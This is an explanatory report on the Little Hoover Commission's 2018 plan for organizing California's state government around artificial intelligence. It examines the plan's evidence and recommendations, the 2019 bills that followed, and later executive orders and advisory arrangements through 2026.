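# The Little Hoover Commission's 2018 plan for organizing California's government for AI

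## What is the Little Hoover Commission, and why did it say California was falling behind on AI?

The Little Hoover Commission's report *Artificial Intelligence: A Roadmap for California* makes ten recommendations on how the state government should organize itself to use artificial intelligence (AI) and plan for its effects, above all on jobs. The Commission sent it to the Legislature's leaders on November 27, 2018, shortly before a new Governor took office. The Commission complained that other governments had begun to plan for AI while California, the home of Silicon Valley, mostly had not.

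The Commission is an independent oversight agency that the Legislature created in 1962. It is named after two federal commissions. According to California Local's *California's Little Hoover Commission*, President Truman formed the first Hoover Commission in 1947 and President Eisenhower revived it in 1953 to propose ways to reorganize the federal government. Former President Herbert Hoover chaired both.

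Under section 8501 of the California Government Code, the state version has 13 members. Nine are members of the public, with five appointed by the Governor, two by the Senate Rules Committee and two by the Speaker of the Assembly. These nine are unpaid, no more than five of them may belong to the same party, and none may hold office in the executive branch. The other four are two senators from different parties and two assemblymembers from different parties. According to the California state budget's entry *8780 Milton Marks Little Hoover Commission*, the Commission carries out four or five reviews of state programs and departments a year and must advise the Legislature on any plan by the Governor to reorganize the executive branch.

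The Little Hoover Commission's job is to help the Governor and Legislature get "economy, efficiency and improved services" out of state government. It can hold hearings and investigate agencies, but it cannot order anyone to do anything. It submits its findings to the Governor and Legislature "for their consideration", and they are free to ignore them. It can also support bills that carry its recommendations and follow up later on what the state has done. It followed up on its second AI report, from December 2024. GovTech's *Little Hoover to Circle Back on AI in Government Report* announced a hearing on how far the state had carried out that report's nine recommendations. Because the 2018 report was advice, a reader in the Governor's office had good reason to ask how strong its evidence was.

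### The study and its witnesses

Commission members and staff reviewed hundreds of articles and white papers. They held one formal hearing, on January 25, 2018, and two advisory meetings, on May 24 and August 23. GovTech's *Artificial intelligence on agenda for oversight panel* listed four panels for the January hearing: AI and employment, the main policy questions, the pros and cons of automation, and the use of AI on social problems such as HIV among homeless youth.

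Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that promotes policies to advance technology, tried to calm fears about AI. In *Testimony of Robert D. Atkinson* (2018), he described a "techno-panic" and criticized a widely cited 2013 estimate by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University that automation put 47 percent of American jobs at risk. He objected that they had counted occupations like fashion modeling, and that productivity had recently grown more slowly in the industries they rated most at risk, with a correlation of minus 0.26. The second objection is weak, since a forecast about machines nobody has installed yet need not match past productivity. He made a better argument from arithmetic. If 47 percent of jobs vanished over 20 years while output stayed the same, output per worker would grow by about 3.1 percent a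 year, which Atkinson said was slower than in the 1960s, a decade of low unemployment. He estimated that at most 8 percent of jobs were at high risk by 2024, and that at most about 20 percent would be automated over the next decade or two. He wanted the state to use AI much more in its own operations and to leave any regulation to the federal government.

Annette Bernhardt, who directed research on low-wage work at the University of California, Berkeley, also doubted that mass automation was near. In *Little Hoover Commission testimony on New Technologies and the Future of Work*, Bernhardt (2018) pointed out that employers often adopt a technology slowly, or only in part, long after it becomes feasible. She worried more about the quality of the remaining jobs. If self-driving trucks took over the highways, city delivery work might grow, and companies might fill it with contractors who drove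 their own trucks and picked up low-paid jobs through an app. She said workers of color, immigrants and women were especially exposed because they depended on the kinds of routine work most open to automation. She also warned the commissioners that research would not settle these questions in time, so policymakers would have to act without the data they were used to.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, focused less on jobs than on what officials knew about AI. In *Interrogatory Answers for Ryan Calo* (2018), he wrote that California should first build up expertise inside government. Without it, officials would "have to take the word of others" about what the technology could do. He thought hiring experts for every agency would cost too much, so he proposed a single standalone commission that would advise lawmakers, courts and agencies and, at least at first, make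 no rules. He also saw the state's purchasing power as a source of influence and said it should check the risks of any AI product before buying it.

Union representatives spoke at the May hearing. Its purpose, according to Techwire's *Hoover Commission to discuss AI regulation, automation at Thursday hearing*, was to work out what data the state needed to prepare for AI. GovTech's *At Hoover Hearing, Data and Labor Emerge as Keys to AI Growth* reported that Commissioner David Beier, who led the study, had deliberately invited organized labor. Tia Orr of the Service Employees International Union described a new system that was supposed to automate enrollment in Medi-Cal, the state's health coverage for people on low incomes. It crashed on its first night, and staff had to contact people themselves. Orr wanted front-line workers involved before anyone designed such a system. In sharp contrast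 to Atkinson, Sara Flocks of the California Labor Federation thought that machines able to learn could replace workers "in every industry and every occupation".

From this the Commission concluded that experts disagreed about how AI would change work but shared a "general consensus" that lawmakers must act quickly. That overstates their agreement about acting quickly. Atkinson wanted better support for displaced workers, but he had complained in writing about "a false sense of urgency".

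### The finding, and the governments California was compared with

The Commission wrote that state government lacked "any single clear leadership and focus" on AI. The state had no strategy for using the technology and had not begun to forecast how AI would affect the state's workforce. In a later follow-up, quoted in Techwire's *Oversight group offers artificial intelligence recommendations*, the Commission said that by 2018 the state had "fallen troublingly behind".

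The Commission named three minor exceptions. The Governor's Office of Business and Economic Development (GO-Biz) worked with 15 regional innovation hubs, whose research specialties included AI, and brought entrepreneurs to Sacramento to meet regulators. The Department of Technology, the state's central IT department, was "beginning to consider" chatbots for state websites, and its nine-week academy for state technology staff did not expressly cover AI. The Department of Food and Agriculture had joined a University of California effort to use a range of farm technology against drought, climate change and invasive species.

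This part of the finding is hard to dispute, because no official had the job of running AI policy and no statewide plan existed. According to GovTech, Sarah Gessler of the state's human resources department also said at the May meeting that departments had not yet included AI in their strategic plans, mostly because they lacked information about it.

The evidence that California was behind other governments is thinner. The Little Hoover Commission's foreign examples were mostly national plans and budgets. The European Commission proposed investing €20 billion in AI research and innovation by the end of 2020, France planned to invest €1.5 billion over five years, and South Korea planned about $2 billion by 2022. These figures are weak evidence of whether French or South Korean ministries were any better organized to use AI than California's agencies.

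Other American states and cities are a fairer comparison for California. The Commission listed nine: Indiana, Massachusetts, Michigan, New York, Vermont, Washington, Hawaii, New York City and Pittsburgh. For seven of them, it cited a task force, commission or working group to study the subject, and it reported no results from any of these groups. Hawaii's group was studying a universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen, rather than AI itself. For New York State, the Commission cited only a bill and described what the new body "would study". Michigan was the strongest case, because a department there was already using machine learning to predict drug-related deaths.

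When the report came out, the Commission's chair, Pedro Nava, named places whose AI initiatives "exceed what our state has done". The announcement mentions three states, Indiana, Massachusetts and Vermont, which had all set up study groups (YubaNet, 2018). California nearly had one too, but SB 1470, a 2018 bill to create a state Commission on the Future of Work, stalled in the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The three states were therefore only slightly ahead of California, mostly because they had begun discussions.

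### Testing the numbers

The Commission had to define AI before it could find out what agencies were doing with it. It defined AI as a quality of any computer program that can "sense, reason, act and adapt like humans", and it included programs that never learn, such as an autopilot that lands a plane. Some participants in its meetings defined AI differently. In May the chief economist of the state's finance department, Irena Asmundson, called AI any algorithm or computer process that automates production or interactions, while Flocks wanted to keep AI and automation separate. Calo had warned in January that there was no agreed definition and that the lack of one would make policy harder.

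The Commission surveyed 84 state agencies in July 2018. Of the 25 that replied, 20 said they were not using AI. Among the uses the Commission described, one office processed notification templates automatically, and another had software that added due dates to a calendar based on deadlines in state law. Most people would call both of these ordinary automation. The Secretary of State's chatbot is a better example of AI.

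A bigger problem is that the Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation and the state's parole board did not reply. Both were using COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime, to help decide whether to release prisoners. The news organization ProPublica had reported in 2016 that in Florida COMPAS was twice as likely to wrongly flag black defendants as high risk, though it did not examine California's use. The survey therefore missed the most consequential AI the Commission found in state government, which the Commission knew of only from other sources. Because 59 agencies did not reply, the survey cannot support Nava's statement that the "overwhelming majority" of departments were not preparing, even if it was probably true.

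The Commission also wrote that "nearly 23 percent" of respondents intended to use AI within the next decade, but no whole number of agencies out of 25 gives that figure. Five would be 20 percent and six would be 24 percent. Five out of 22 is about 22.7 percent, so perhaps three agencies skipped the question.

The best-known number in the report is that AI could affect "from 1 million to 11 million California jobs". In its endnote the Commission started from 18,783,600 employed Californians and cited two studies, the Oxford one and a 2017 study by the consulting firm McKinsey. The arithmetic is easy to redo:

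| Share | What the researchers estimated | Share of 18,783,600 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | Upper limit on jobs that machines could take over entirely (McKinsey) | 0.94 million |
| 47 percent | Jobs at risk of automation (Oxford) | 8.8 million |
| 60 percent | Occupations in which machines could do about a third of the work (McKinsey) | 11.3 million |

The two percentages in the endnote, 5 and 47, give a range of roughly 1 to 9 million. To reach 11 million, the Commission must have used the 60 percent, which appears in the main text as the share of jobs that AI might change. But McKinsey's 60 percent was a share of *occupations*, which employ very different numbers of people. If 60 percent of occupations could be partly automated but employed only a quarter of all workers, only a quarter of workers would be affected. Bernhardt had given the commissioners the figure correctly in January,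 and it appears correctly in the report's chapter on employment. The headline range also combines two measures, since the low end counts jobs that disappear and the high end counts jobs that change in part.

The $400 billion that AI was expected to add to California's economy by 2030 came from McKinsey's worldwide estimate of $13 trillion. The Commission cited figures for California's output and the world's, so it seems to have given the state a proportional share of that total, about 3 percent. That is a reasonable rough guess, but it fits badly with the report's warning of a race in which "only the winner takes all", because California would then get far more or far less than its share.

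The Commission said general AI, meaning a system that outdoes people across many kinds of thinking, was "likely several decades away or more". Atkinson was more skeptical, and rated its chance of emerging within a century about as high as the chance of an asteroid destroying the earth.

### The ten recommendations

In California an agency, headed by a cabinet secretary, usually oversees several departments, while a standalone department has no agency above it. The Commission addressed both, along with the Governor, the Legislature and the state's schools and universities:

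1. The Governor should appoint an AI special advisor in the cabinet.
2. Every state agency or standalone department should have to designate a chief AI officer.
3. The Governor and Legislature should encourage independent offices, such as the State Controller and the public universities' governing boards, to designate one too.
4. Every agency should write a strategic plan for using AI and limiting the harm to jobs.
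5. State government, schools, universities and training providers should draw up and carry out a joint plan to prepare future workers.
6. The state should collect better data on jobs and skills and share it widely, with privacy protections.
7. The Governor and Legislature should create an AI commission of experts to develop demonstration projects for critical state services.
8. They should keep encouraging investment and research in AI within an ethical framework.
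9. They should improve data on at-risk jobs, and consider having the Employment Development Department, which publishes the state's job projections, ask employers about automation.
10. They should promote apprenticeships and other training for workers whose jobs AI may displace or change.

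## Who would have been in charge of AI, and did California ever create the posts?

The Little Hoover Commission complained that nobody in state government was in charge of AI. Its first three recommendations would have given that job to one person close to the Governor, one in each agency, and one in each of several offices the Governor does not control. Two bills in 2019 took up parts of the idea, but neither became law. In August 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered every agency to have an AI officer, though the purpose was cybersecurity.

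### How the chain would have worked

The AI special advisor would have sat in the Governor's cabinet and reported to the Governor, directly or through someone the Governor chose. The Commission listed three main duties:

- **Coordinate** with the people handling AI in state and local agencies, in the offices of other elected state officials and in the public universities.
- **Write a plan** for using AI across state government, including how to retrain workers whose jobs would change, and oversee the "safe, beneficial and transparent deployment" of the technology.
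- **Report to the Governor every year** on how well agencies and standalone departments were planning for AI and using it.

Each agency or standalone department would have had a chief AI officer to draw up and carry out its AI strategy. The officer would also have considered whether any department inside the agency needed its own AI officer. Chief AI officers would have reported to their agency's secretary and only "coordinated" with the advisor. This is normal, since the secretary answers for what the agency does, but it would have given the advisor no authority over the officers. The Commission also forgot that a standalone department has no agency secretary. Presumably it meant the officer there to report to the department's director.

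It is hard to tell how many chief AI officers the Commission had in mind. The California Legislature's *Government Code section 11546.1*, which sets out who runs information technology (IT) in state government, defines only nine bodies as a "state agency", but the Commission had sent its own survey to 84 bodies. Appointing nine officers would have been cheap, while appointing close to 84 would have run into Calo's objection about cost.

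The Commission asked the Governor and Legislature only to "encourage" a chief AI officer for the State Controller, the Treasurer, the Secretary of State and each of the two public university systems. This was probably because none of the five works for the Governor. Voters elect the first three, and separate boards govern the universities. But the Legislature regularly gives the elected officers duties by statute, and it can do the same to the California State University. Only the University of California has broad protection from the Legislature under the state constitution, so the Commission could probably have asked for a binding requirement for the other four. Leaving them out weakened the plan, because the Secretary of State's chatbot was one of the clearer examples of AI in the Commission's survey.

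### Following one tool through the chain

The Commission suggested that AI could predict where wildfires will start. Suppose staff at Cal Fire, the state's firefighting department, want to buy a program that does this every morning. Cal Fire belongs to the Natural Resources Agency, so under the plan the staff would take the idea to that agency's chief AI officer, or to Cal Fire's own if the agency had created one. The officer would fit the program into the agency's AI strategy and ask the agency's secretary to support it.

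The officer would also tell the AI special advisor, who might know that the state's emergency services office was about to buy something similar, or that a University of California laboratory had already built one. The advisor could bring these people together but could not make the laboratory share its work or a county fire department use the result.

Suppose the tool works badly in remote areas with few weather stations, and crews end up in the wrong places. The secretary or the Governor could stop it, the Department of Technology could refuse to approve the project, and the Legislature could refuse to fund it. The Commission wanted the advisor to oversee safe deployment but gave the advisor no power to stop anything. The advisor would have had to persuade one of the others to act or record the problem in the next annual report. The advisor would have had the same two options if the tool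 worked well but the secretary did not want it.

An advisor with the Governor's full support might win most of these arguments anyway, but that support depends on the Governor's attention. In the letter that opens the 2018 report, Nava warned that wildfires, homelessness and health care costs would compete with AI for the new administration's attention. The advisor would most need the Governor's help with a wildfire tool during a bad fire season, when the Governor would have the least time to help.

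The Commission's three recommendations also include no budget or staff for any of the posts. The Commission urged lawmakers to act early in 2019 but set no date for appointing the advisor or finishing the statewide plan.

### The two bills of 2019

Republican Senator Ling Ling Chang introduced the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 348* (2019) in February 2019. Its first version would have required the secretaries of certain agencies to write plans for using AI. According to Techwire, it would also have encouraged Newsom to appoint a special AI advisor, and encouraged the appointment of chief AI officers in the same five independent offices the Commission had named.

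In May, the California Legislature amended the bill so that only the Department of Technology and the Department of Motor Vehicles had to write plans. In June it removed the Department of Motor Vehicles as well. By then the bill did not mention chief AI officers inside the Governor's own agencies, the only AI posts that the Commission had wanted to make compulsory. The advisor's job was also smaller. The advisor would have coordinated with other governments and written a statewide plan, but the bill did not mention overseeing deployment or reporting every year.

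LegiScan's *CA SB348*, a bill-tracking page, records that the bill passed the Senate in May and went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The committee was due to hear it on August 14, but Chang asked to cancel the hearing, and the bill died there. Its failure made little difference to the advisor post, because a Governor can appoint an advisor without a law, and the bill would only have encouraged the appointment, not required it.

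Assemblymember Rudy Salas, a Democrat, took a different approach. The March version of his *Assembly Bill No. 594* (California Legislature, 2019) would have required the Director of Technology to appoint a single Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer by January 1, 2021. The officer would have evaluated the state's use of AI, advised the director on it, and advised the state's workforce board on retraining people whose jobs AI might displace or change.

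Salas's officer would have ranked far below the Commission's advisor. The Department of Technology is part of the Government Operations Agency, so the officer would have worked under a director, who worked under a secretary, who worked under the Governor. An officer at that level would have had difficulty telling the secretary of another agency what to do. But the officer would have worked inside the department that approves and oversees the state's IT projects, which may well have been more useful than a seat in the cabinet. In the wildfire case, for example, the officer could have advised the director to withhold approval until Cal Fire fixed the tool.

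In May the California Legislature removed an advisory commission from the bill but kept the officer. The final version dropped the officer's title and workforce duty, and provided only that the director "may designate a position" to evaluate AI. The only requirement remaining was that the department adopt guidelines on the state's use of AI by January 1, 2021. According to LegiScan's *Votes*, the Senate approved this version by 39 to 0 and the Assembly by 79 to 0.

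Newsom vetoed AB 594 on October 2, 2019. In *AB 594 Veto Message*, Newsom (2019) wrote that a law was "not necessary" because the Department of Technology was already responsible for evaluating technologies such as AI, and a new Future of Work Commission was studying AI's effects on work and the economy. The Legislature had passed the bill with far more than the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto, but in January 2020 the Assembly took the veto off its agenda without a vote.

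Newsom had a good argument about the post, because by then the bill only allowed the director to create one, which the director could probably have done anyway. The guidelines were different, because the bill set the department a deadline for finishing them and the veto removed it.

### The Commission asks again

On January 25, 2021, a little over three weeks after AB 594's deadline would have passed, the Commission published a follow-up to its 2018 report. The Commission said the state had made progress, citing the Artificial Intelligence Community of Practice, which the Department of Technology had started the previous fall. Anyone interested could join this network to share knowledge about AI projects. It could do some of the coordinating the Commission had wanted from an advisor, but as a voluntary network it could not write the state's plan or settle disputes between agencies.

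The Commission therefore asked again for an AI special advisor in the cabinet. Its executive director, Ethan Rarick, told Techwire that it "didn't want to be overly prescriptive" about the statewide plan, because technology and the state's needs would change. That is a sensible reason to leave the plan's contents open, but a weaker one for not saying what the advisor could do when an agency refused to follow the plan.

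Pam Haase, a deputy director at the Department of Technology, replied much as Newsom had in 2019. Haase told Techwire that the department was already evaluating AI under its existing legal authority and was "currently in the policy planning process" with several departments to make sure they used AI ethically.

This reply is the best available test of Newsom's claim that no law was needed. Almost 16 months after the veto, the department was still planning its policy, while AB 594 would have required it to adopt guidelines by then. The COVID-19 pandemic had taken up much of that time, and the department might have missed a legal deadline too, but a missed deadline would have given lawmakers something specific to ask about.

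The Commission later seems to have put less emphasis on a single leader. GovTech's list of the nine recommendations in the Commission's 2024 report includes a state AI council and a state AI computing center, but no advisor in the cabinet.

### An AI officer in every agency, for cybersecurity

From 2023 Newsom directed the state's use of AI largely through executive orders, which are written instructions to state agencies that don't need a vote of the Legislature. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (September 2026) lists earlier ones from September 2023 and March 2026. It credits "my Administration" with the purchasing guidelines, training and pilot projects that followed the 2023 order. The Governor thus provided some of the push from the top that the Commission had asked for in 2018, though executive orders last only as long as Governors choose to keep them.

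On August 10, 2026, Newsom told every state agency to designate an AI Cybersecurity Officer, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new AI cyber defense program* (2026). The officers were part of a new program at the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the state's hub for information about cyber threats. The program would use AI to find weak points in networks and respond to attacks. The Governor's office explained that AI developers had recently reported systems carrying out sophisticated cyber operations by themselves in controlled tests, and that attackers were using AI more cheaply and effectively than before.

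This looks a lot like the Commission's second recommendation, with one named person in each agency, but the job is much narrower. In the wildfire case, an AI Cybersecurity Officer might warn Cal Fire that hackers could tamper with the predictions. The officer would not be responsible for whether the predictions were any good, or for what the tool would do to the jobs of the people who used to make them.

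The announcement also leaves open some of the same questions as the 2018 report. It gives no budget for the officers and does not specify when they will be chosen or whom they will report to. Agencies may not need new people to fill the posts. Section 11546.1 already requires each agency to have an information security officer, who reports to its chief information officer, and an agency might give that person a second title.

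Other work on AI security went to existing IT staff. The California Office of Information Security's *Defending at the Speed of AI* (June 2026), a guide to preparing for attackers who use AI, is addressed mainly to agencies' chief information officers and security officers.

### A separate AI post, or the Chief Information Officer?

The case for leaving AI with the State Chief Information Officer, who is also the Director of Technology, is that this official already has the powers the Commission's advisor lacked. Under California's IT law, the head of an agency appoints its chief information officer, but the Department of Technology must approve the choice. That officer oversees the IT budgets of the agency's departments and makes sure they follow state IT policy. Within each department, another chief information officer supervises IT staff, purchases and contracts. If Cal Fire wanted to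 buy a prediction tool, the purchase would go through these officers even if the state had no dedicated AI official. A separate advisor would have needed their help with nearly everything.

But their legal duties are about running technology. Section 11546.1 covers budgets, systems, security and compliance. It does not require anyone to work out which jobs a new system will change, or whether a service should be automated at all. The Commission wanted its advisor to deal with jobs as well as technology, and the Medi-Cal enrollment failure that Orr described involved both.

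The state's early record also counts somewhat against relying on the IT department alone. In 2018 the state was only beginning to consider chatbots, and in early 2021 it was still planning its AI policy. This evidence is weak, because an advisor with no budget or staff might not have moved any faster.

The Commission could have avoided much of this choice by borrowing from the IT law. Secretaries could have appointed their own chief AI officers subject to the advisor's approval, just as they appoint chief information officers subject to the Department of Technology's. The Commission could also have required the advisor to sign off on large AI projects before the department approved them. With those two powers and a deadline for the statewide plan, the advisor could have held up the faulty wildfire tool without first getting the Governor's attention.

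When he takes office in January 2027, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra could appoint an AI special advisor without waiting for the Legislature. Giving the advisor a legal share in the Department of Technology's power to approve projects would require a new law.

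## How were planning and outside advice meant to work, and what did the state do instead?

Under the Little Hoover Commission's proposal, the AI special advisor and the chief AI officers would have spent much of their time writing plans, one for the whole state and one for each agency. The commission also wanted a group of experts to test AI in important public services. Lawmakers introduced three bills on expert groups in 2019, but none became law. Governor Newsom later addressed some of the same issues through executive orders and partnerships, mostly for generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request.

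### A plan for every agency

Recommendation 4 would have required every state agency to write a strategic plan for using AI in its public services and internal work. Each plan would have had to fit within an ethical framework and include ways to limit the effect on jobs and on job classifications, the categories the state uses to group its workers. The Little Hoover Commission thought AI could matter most in agencies responsible for health, safety, law enforcement and natural resources.

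The Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation, which was using COMPAS to help decide whether to release prisoners, would have benefited from such a plan. A useful plan would have covered how the department tested the program for errors and bias, who could overrule a score, and how the work of parole staff would change. Lawmakers could then have compared the department's actions with its plan.

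The Commission's planning recommendation covered "departments, boards, commissions and the like" as well as agencies. But the Commission would have required chief AI officers only in agencies and standalone departments, and made them optional elsewhere. Some bodies might therefore have had to write a plan without an AI officer of their own.

The Commission also didn't say whether the advisor's statewide plan or the agencies' plans should come first, so it is unclear how they would have fitted together. Starting with the statewide plan seems better, because agencies could have built on it and shared tools and retraining programs. If the agencies had gone first, the advisor would have had to combine dozens of documents written on different assumptions. The Commission also gave nobody the power to approve or reject an agency's plan, so the advisor could only have reported a bad one to the Governor.

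The Commission also did not assign anyone to write the ethical framework. One candidate was the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 guidelines that more than 1,200 AI and robotics researchers had signed. The Legislature had endorsed them in September 2018 through a resolution by Republican Assemblymember Kevin Kiley. One principle is that people should be able to control the data they generate, and another is that everyone should share in the prosperity AI creates. These principles are too general to settle most of an agency's decisions, and two departments could accept them and still disagree about whether to use COMPAS.

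A bigger obstacle, as Gessler had told the Commission, was that departments knew little about AI. They needed someone to teach them, and a legal duty to write about AI, like the one SB 348 would have created, would not have met that need. Many might have turned in pages of generalities.

### The experts and the public

In Recommendation 7, the Little Hoover Commission called for an AI commission of experts from private industry, governments, nonprofits, unions and academia. The AI commission's tasks would have been to develop demonstration projects for critical state services, bring the successful ones into regular use, and improve how state government uses data science.

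In the wildfire case, the experts might have tried the prediction tool in one region for a season and compared its predictions with where fires started. If it did well, Cal Fire could have adopted it across the state. Outsiders can design and judge a trial like this, but they would have had much more trouble putting the tool into service statewide, because Cal Fire's managers would control the necessary staff and computer systems.

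The introduction to the 2018 report describes a different body, "an appropriate cross-agency commission" to go with the new cabinet post. That sounds like a committee of officials. Officials could have promised staff and data, but they would have been less likely to criticize their own agencies. A mixed body was possible, since Recommendation 7 includes people from "governments", but the Commission never said which it wanted. It also didn't say who would appoint the members, how many there would be, or how to stop members from industry favoring projects their employers could sell.

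The parole board would have gained more from the advisory commission Calo had proposed than from a demonstration project, which mainly helps an agency still deciding whether to adopt a tool. The board already had COMPAS and needed someone to explain how far to trust its scores.

The Commission also wanted to involve the general public. It argued that relatively few people make most decisions in state government, often without full transparency, while AI would affect nearly all students and most workers. Despite heavy press coverage, people still had little idea what AI was or how it could be applied. The Commission suggested public hearings, videos and interactive presentations, and online surveys like those in Denmark, France and the United Kingdom. It wanted the state to listen to the public as much as inform it. It also thought the state should set aside money to study ethical, social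 and legal questions, as the Human Genome Project had done.

Nava's opening letter put public engagement first among the themes of the Commission's agenda. None of the ten recommendations covers it, apart from a request in Recommendation 5 for public input into the workforce plan, so no official would have had the job of organizing public engagement.

### The three bills

Assemblymember Ed Chau, a Democrat, took up Recommendation 7 in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 976* (2019). The bill would have created an eight-member Artificial Intelligence in State Government Services Commission. The Governor would have appointed four members, including at least one from organized labor and one from the private sector, and one of the four would have been the chair. Legislative leaders would have appointed two more. The other two members would have been the directors of technology and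 finance, who both work for the Governor, so six of the eight would have been the Governor's appointees or subordinates.

The body proposed in Chau's bill would have gathered ideas from the public every year on how AI could improve state services. It would also have proposed a plan for finding demonstration projects and bringing successful ones into regular use. This was a weaker role than in Recommendation 7, under which the experts would have developed the projects themselves. The bill made the body "advisory only" and would have abolished it on January 1, 2025. In July 2019 lawmakers moved the deadline for its first recommendations from November 2020 to November 2021.

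Kiley's AB 459 would have given the same body another job, recommending minimum standards for the state's own use of AI by November 1, 2020. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 459* (2019), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, had proposed such standards in its letter supporting AB 976. The standards would have covered accountability, safety and security, privacy, and the monitoring of effects such as bias and job losses. They were closer to the ethical framework that Recommendation 4 needed than anything in the 2018 report.

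The standards would also have included an appeals process. The draft allowed appeals against decisions "to use" AI tools, and Kiley agreed to change this to decisions "made by" AI tools. The committee treated the change as the correction of a drafting error, but it would have affected what people could appeal. The original wording might have let someone challenge the parole board's choice to use COMPAS at all. The new wording was better suited to a prisoner challenging the result in his own case, but it might have excluded COMPAS, the tool that most needed an appeals process, because COMPAS only informs the board's decision.

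Democratic Assemblymember Ian Calderon's *Assembly Bill No. 1576* (California Legislature, 2019) would have had the Secretary of Government Operations appoint a working group to study how private California businesses developed and used AI and to recommend good practices by July 2021. Only one of the group's 21 members would have had a background in labor or workforce development. The group might have produced useful advice on bias or safety, but it would have done little to help state departments plan.

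AB 976 and AB 1576 passed the Assembly and then stalled in the Senate after amendments in the summer of 2019. AB 459 failed with Chau's AB 976, because it could take effect only if that bill did so by January 1, 2020. None of the three reached Newsom, so there is no veto message to explain why they failed. Newsom did veto AB 594, arguing that the Department of Technology was already evaluating AI. That argument would have been weaker against AB 976, because the department's own staff cannot supply outside advice.

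### Orders and partnerships

The first substitute, the Department of Technology's 2020 Artificial Intelligence Community of Practice, was a voluntary network, not a plan or a formal advisory body. Outside experts sometimes spoke to state staff. The California Department of Technology's *Shaping AI in State Government* (2025) describes a talk by a Dr. Plumb to a group called the AIC. Plumb urged the group to consider infrastructure, workforce and governance at the start of an AI project. In Plumb's experience, having users and builders work side by side in 90-day rounds had produced a basic working system in about 18 months.

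Newsom went much further on September 6, 2023, with Executive Order N-12-23. The California Governor's Office gave four state bodies, including the Department of Technology, 60 days to work with other agencies and their employees and report on the most promising uses of generative AI in state government. StateScoop's *California Gov. Newsom orders study of generative AI use in state government* reported that agencies also had to assess how AI could affect their work, the state's economy and its energy use. The California Government Operations Agency's *Generative AI (GenAI) Executive Order* names that agency as leader of the work across the administration.

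Several reports followed the order. The State of California's *Reports*, an official list, includes a November 2023 report on benefits and risks, a July 2024 report on preparing state workers, and December 2024 guidelines on how generative AI affects vulnerable groups. Together with the order, these came closer to the advisor's statewide plan than anything before them. Newsom had also given named bodies a deadline, which the Commission had not done in 2018. But the order was about generative AI, so it did not cover COMPAS, which produces a risk score from information about a prisoner, even though COMPAS affects people's lives far more than most chatbots do.

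State law now contains a weak version of Recommendation 4. Under *Government Code section 11549.65*, every agency or department "shall consider" where buying and using generative AI could improve its operations, and its lawyers must consider how the technology affects the rules it administers. The section does not require anyone to write a plan, and an agency that only has to consider something leaves outsiders very little to check.

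The closest match to the proposed AI commission came in December 2025, when the California Governor's Office announced two arrangements in *Governor Newsom launches new initiatives to partner with tech policy experts* (2025). The first, the California Innovation Council, is an advisory body with four working groups, on children's online safety, technology fraud, government services, and the economy and workforce. It has 33 listed members, only seven of whom work on government services. None is listed as a union representative, although former US Senator Laphonza Butler once led a large union of care workers.

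The second arrangement, the Emerging Technology Accelerator, is a set of formal partnerships rather than a plan or an advisory body. Stanford, UC Berkeley, the Mozilla Foundation and three other organizations are to help the state "design, develop, deploy, and evaluate" products that improve public services. This is much the same work as the first two tasks the Commission set for its experts, but the Accelerator solves the problem of adoption better because the partners work directly with the Department of Technology and other state bodies.

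The Governor, not a law, created both arrangements, so Becerra could drop them. The working group on children's safety has a more immediate problem because its leader, the Governor's wife, Jennifer Siebel Newsom, loses her official role when her husband leaves office in January 2027.

On March 30, 2026, Newsom signed another order, *Executive Order N-5-26*, mostly about purchasing. It gave the state's purchasing and technology departments 120 days to recommend new certifications for companies that want state contracts. In these certifications, companies would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. Calo had wanted the state itself to check a product's risks. A company's own account of its safeguards is weaker evidence, though it would at least give the state a written promise to hold the company to.

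In the March order, Newsom also told the Government Operations Agency and the departments under it to update the State Digital Strategy, a statewide technology plan, with ways that generative AI could make government more open and its services easier to reach. He did not ask for the update to cover job losses, which the Commission had wanted every plan to address. He also told the agency and its departments to share good practices through the State Technology Council and the 2020 community of practice.

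The state gained a smaller source of outside advice in July. Friedrich (2026), in *CCST Launches California AI Science Residency Program on Frontier AI Safety*, announced that the California Council on Science and Technology had placed one science advisor in the Department of Technology and another in the Governor's emergency services office. They advise on the safety of frontier AI, the most advanced models.

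The state also held a large public consultation, nearly eight years after the Commission asked for one. In May 2026 Newsom opened Engaged California, an online program for discussing public policy, to every resident. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), participants most supported three ideas: holding AI companies responsible for harm they cause, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. One participant wanted companies to test models for bias before releasing them.

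The consultation did what the Commission meant by listening, and the Governor's office said the results would help guide policy, but it is neither a plan nor an advisory body. Anyone could take part, and people with strong opinions about AI were probably more likely to do so, so the results may not match what Californians in general think. The three leading ideas are also mostly about companies and data centers, so they give a department little help in deciding how to use AI in its own work.

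### The Commission's second report

The Commission returned to the subject in December 2024 with *Artificial Intelligence and California State Government*. GovTech listed its nine recommendations, and several of them have roots in the 2018 report:

| 2024 recommendation | Closest idea in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Create a state AI computing center | None |
| Create a state AI council | The AI special advisor and the proposed AI commission |
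| Give state workers general-purpose generative AI tools | None |
| Remove barriers to adoption in agencies | Agency strategic plans |
| Improve purchasing and risk assessment | Purchasing rules, as one of several options |
| Give workers ways to offer input | Consulting workers and unions on the workforce plan |
| Educate the public about the tools government uses | Public engagement |
| Set up a legislative committee on public-sector AI | None |
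| Extend the generative AI rules on purchasing and risk to all technologies with "significant risk" | None |

According to Government Technology's *California Employees Should All Get AI Training*, the council would oversee the government's use of AI. The Commission's 2018 plan gave that duty to a single advisor, while its experts were to run demonstration projects. A council would depend less on one person's standing with the Governor. But it could be slower, and it would need some power over agencies to do better than the advisor would have.

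The last recommendation would fix the biggest gap in Newsom's 2023 order. It would apply the state's purchasing and risk rules to every system that poses significant risk, so they would cover COMPAS as well as chatbots.

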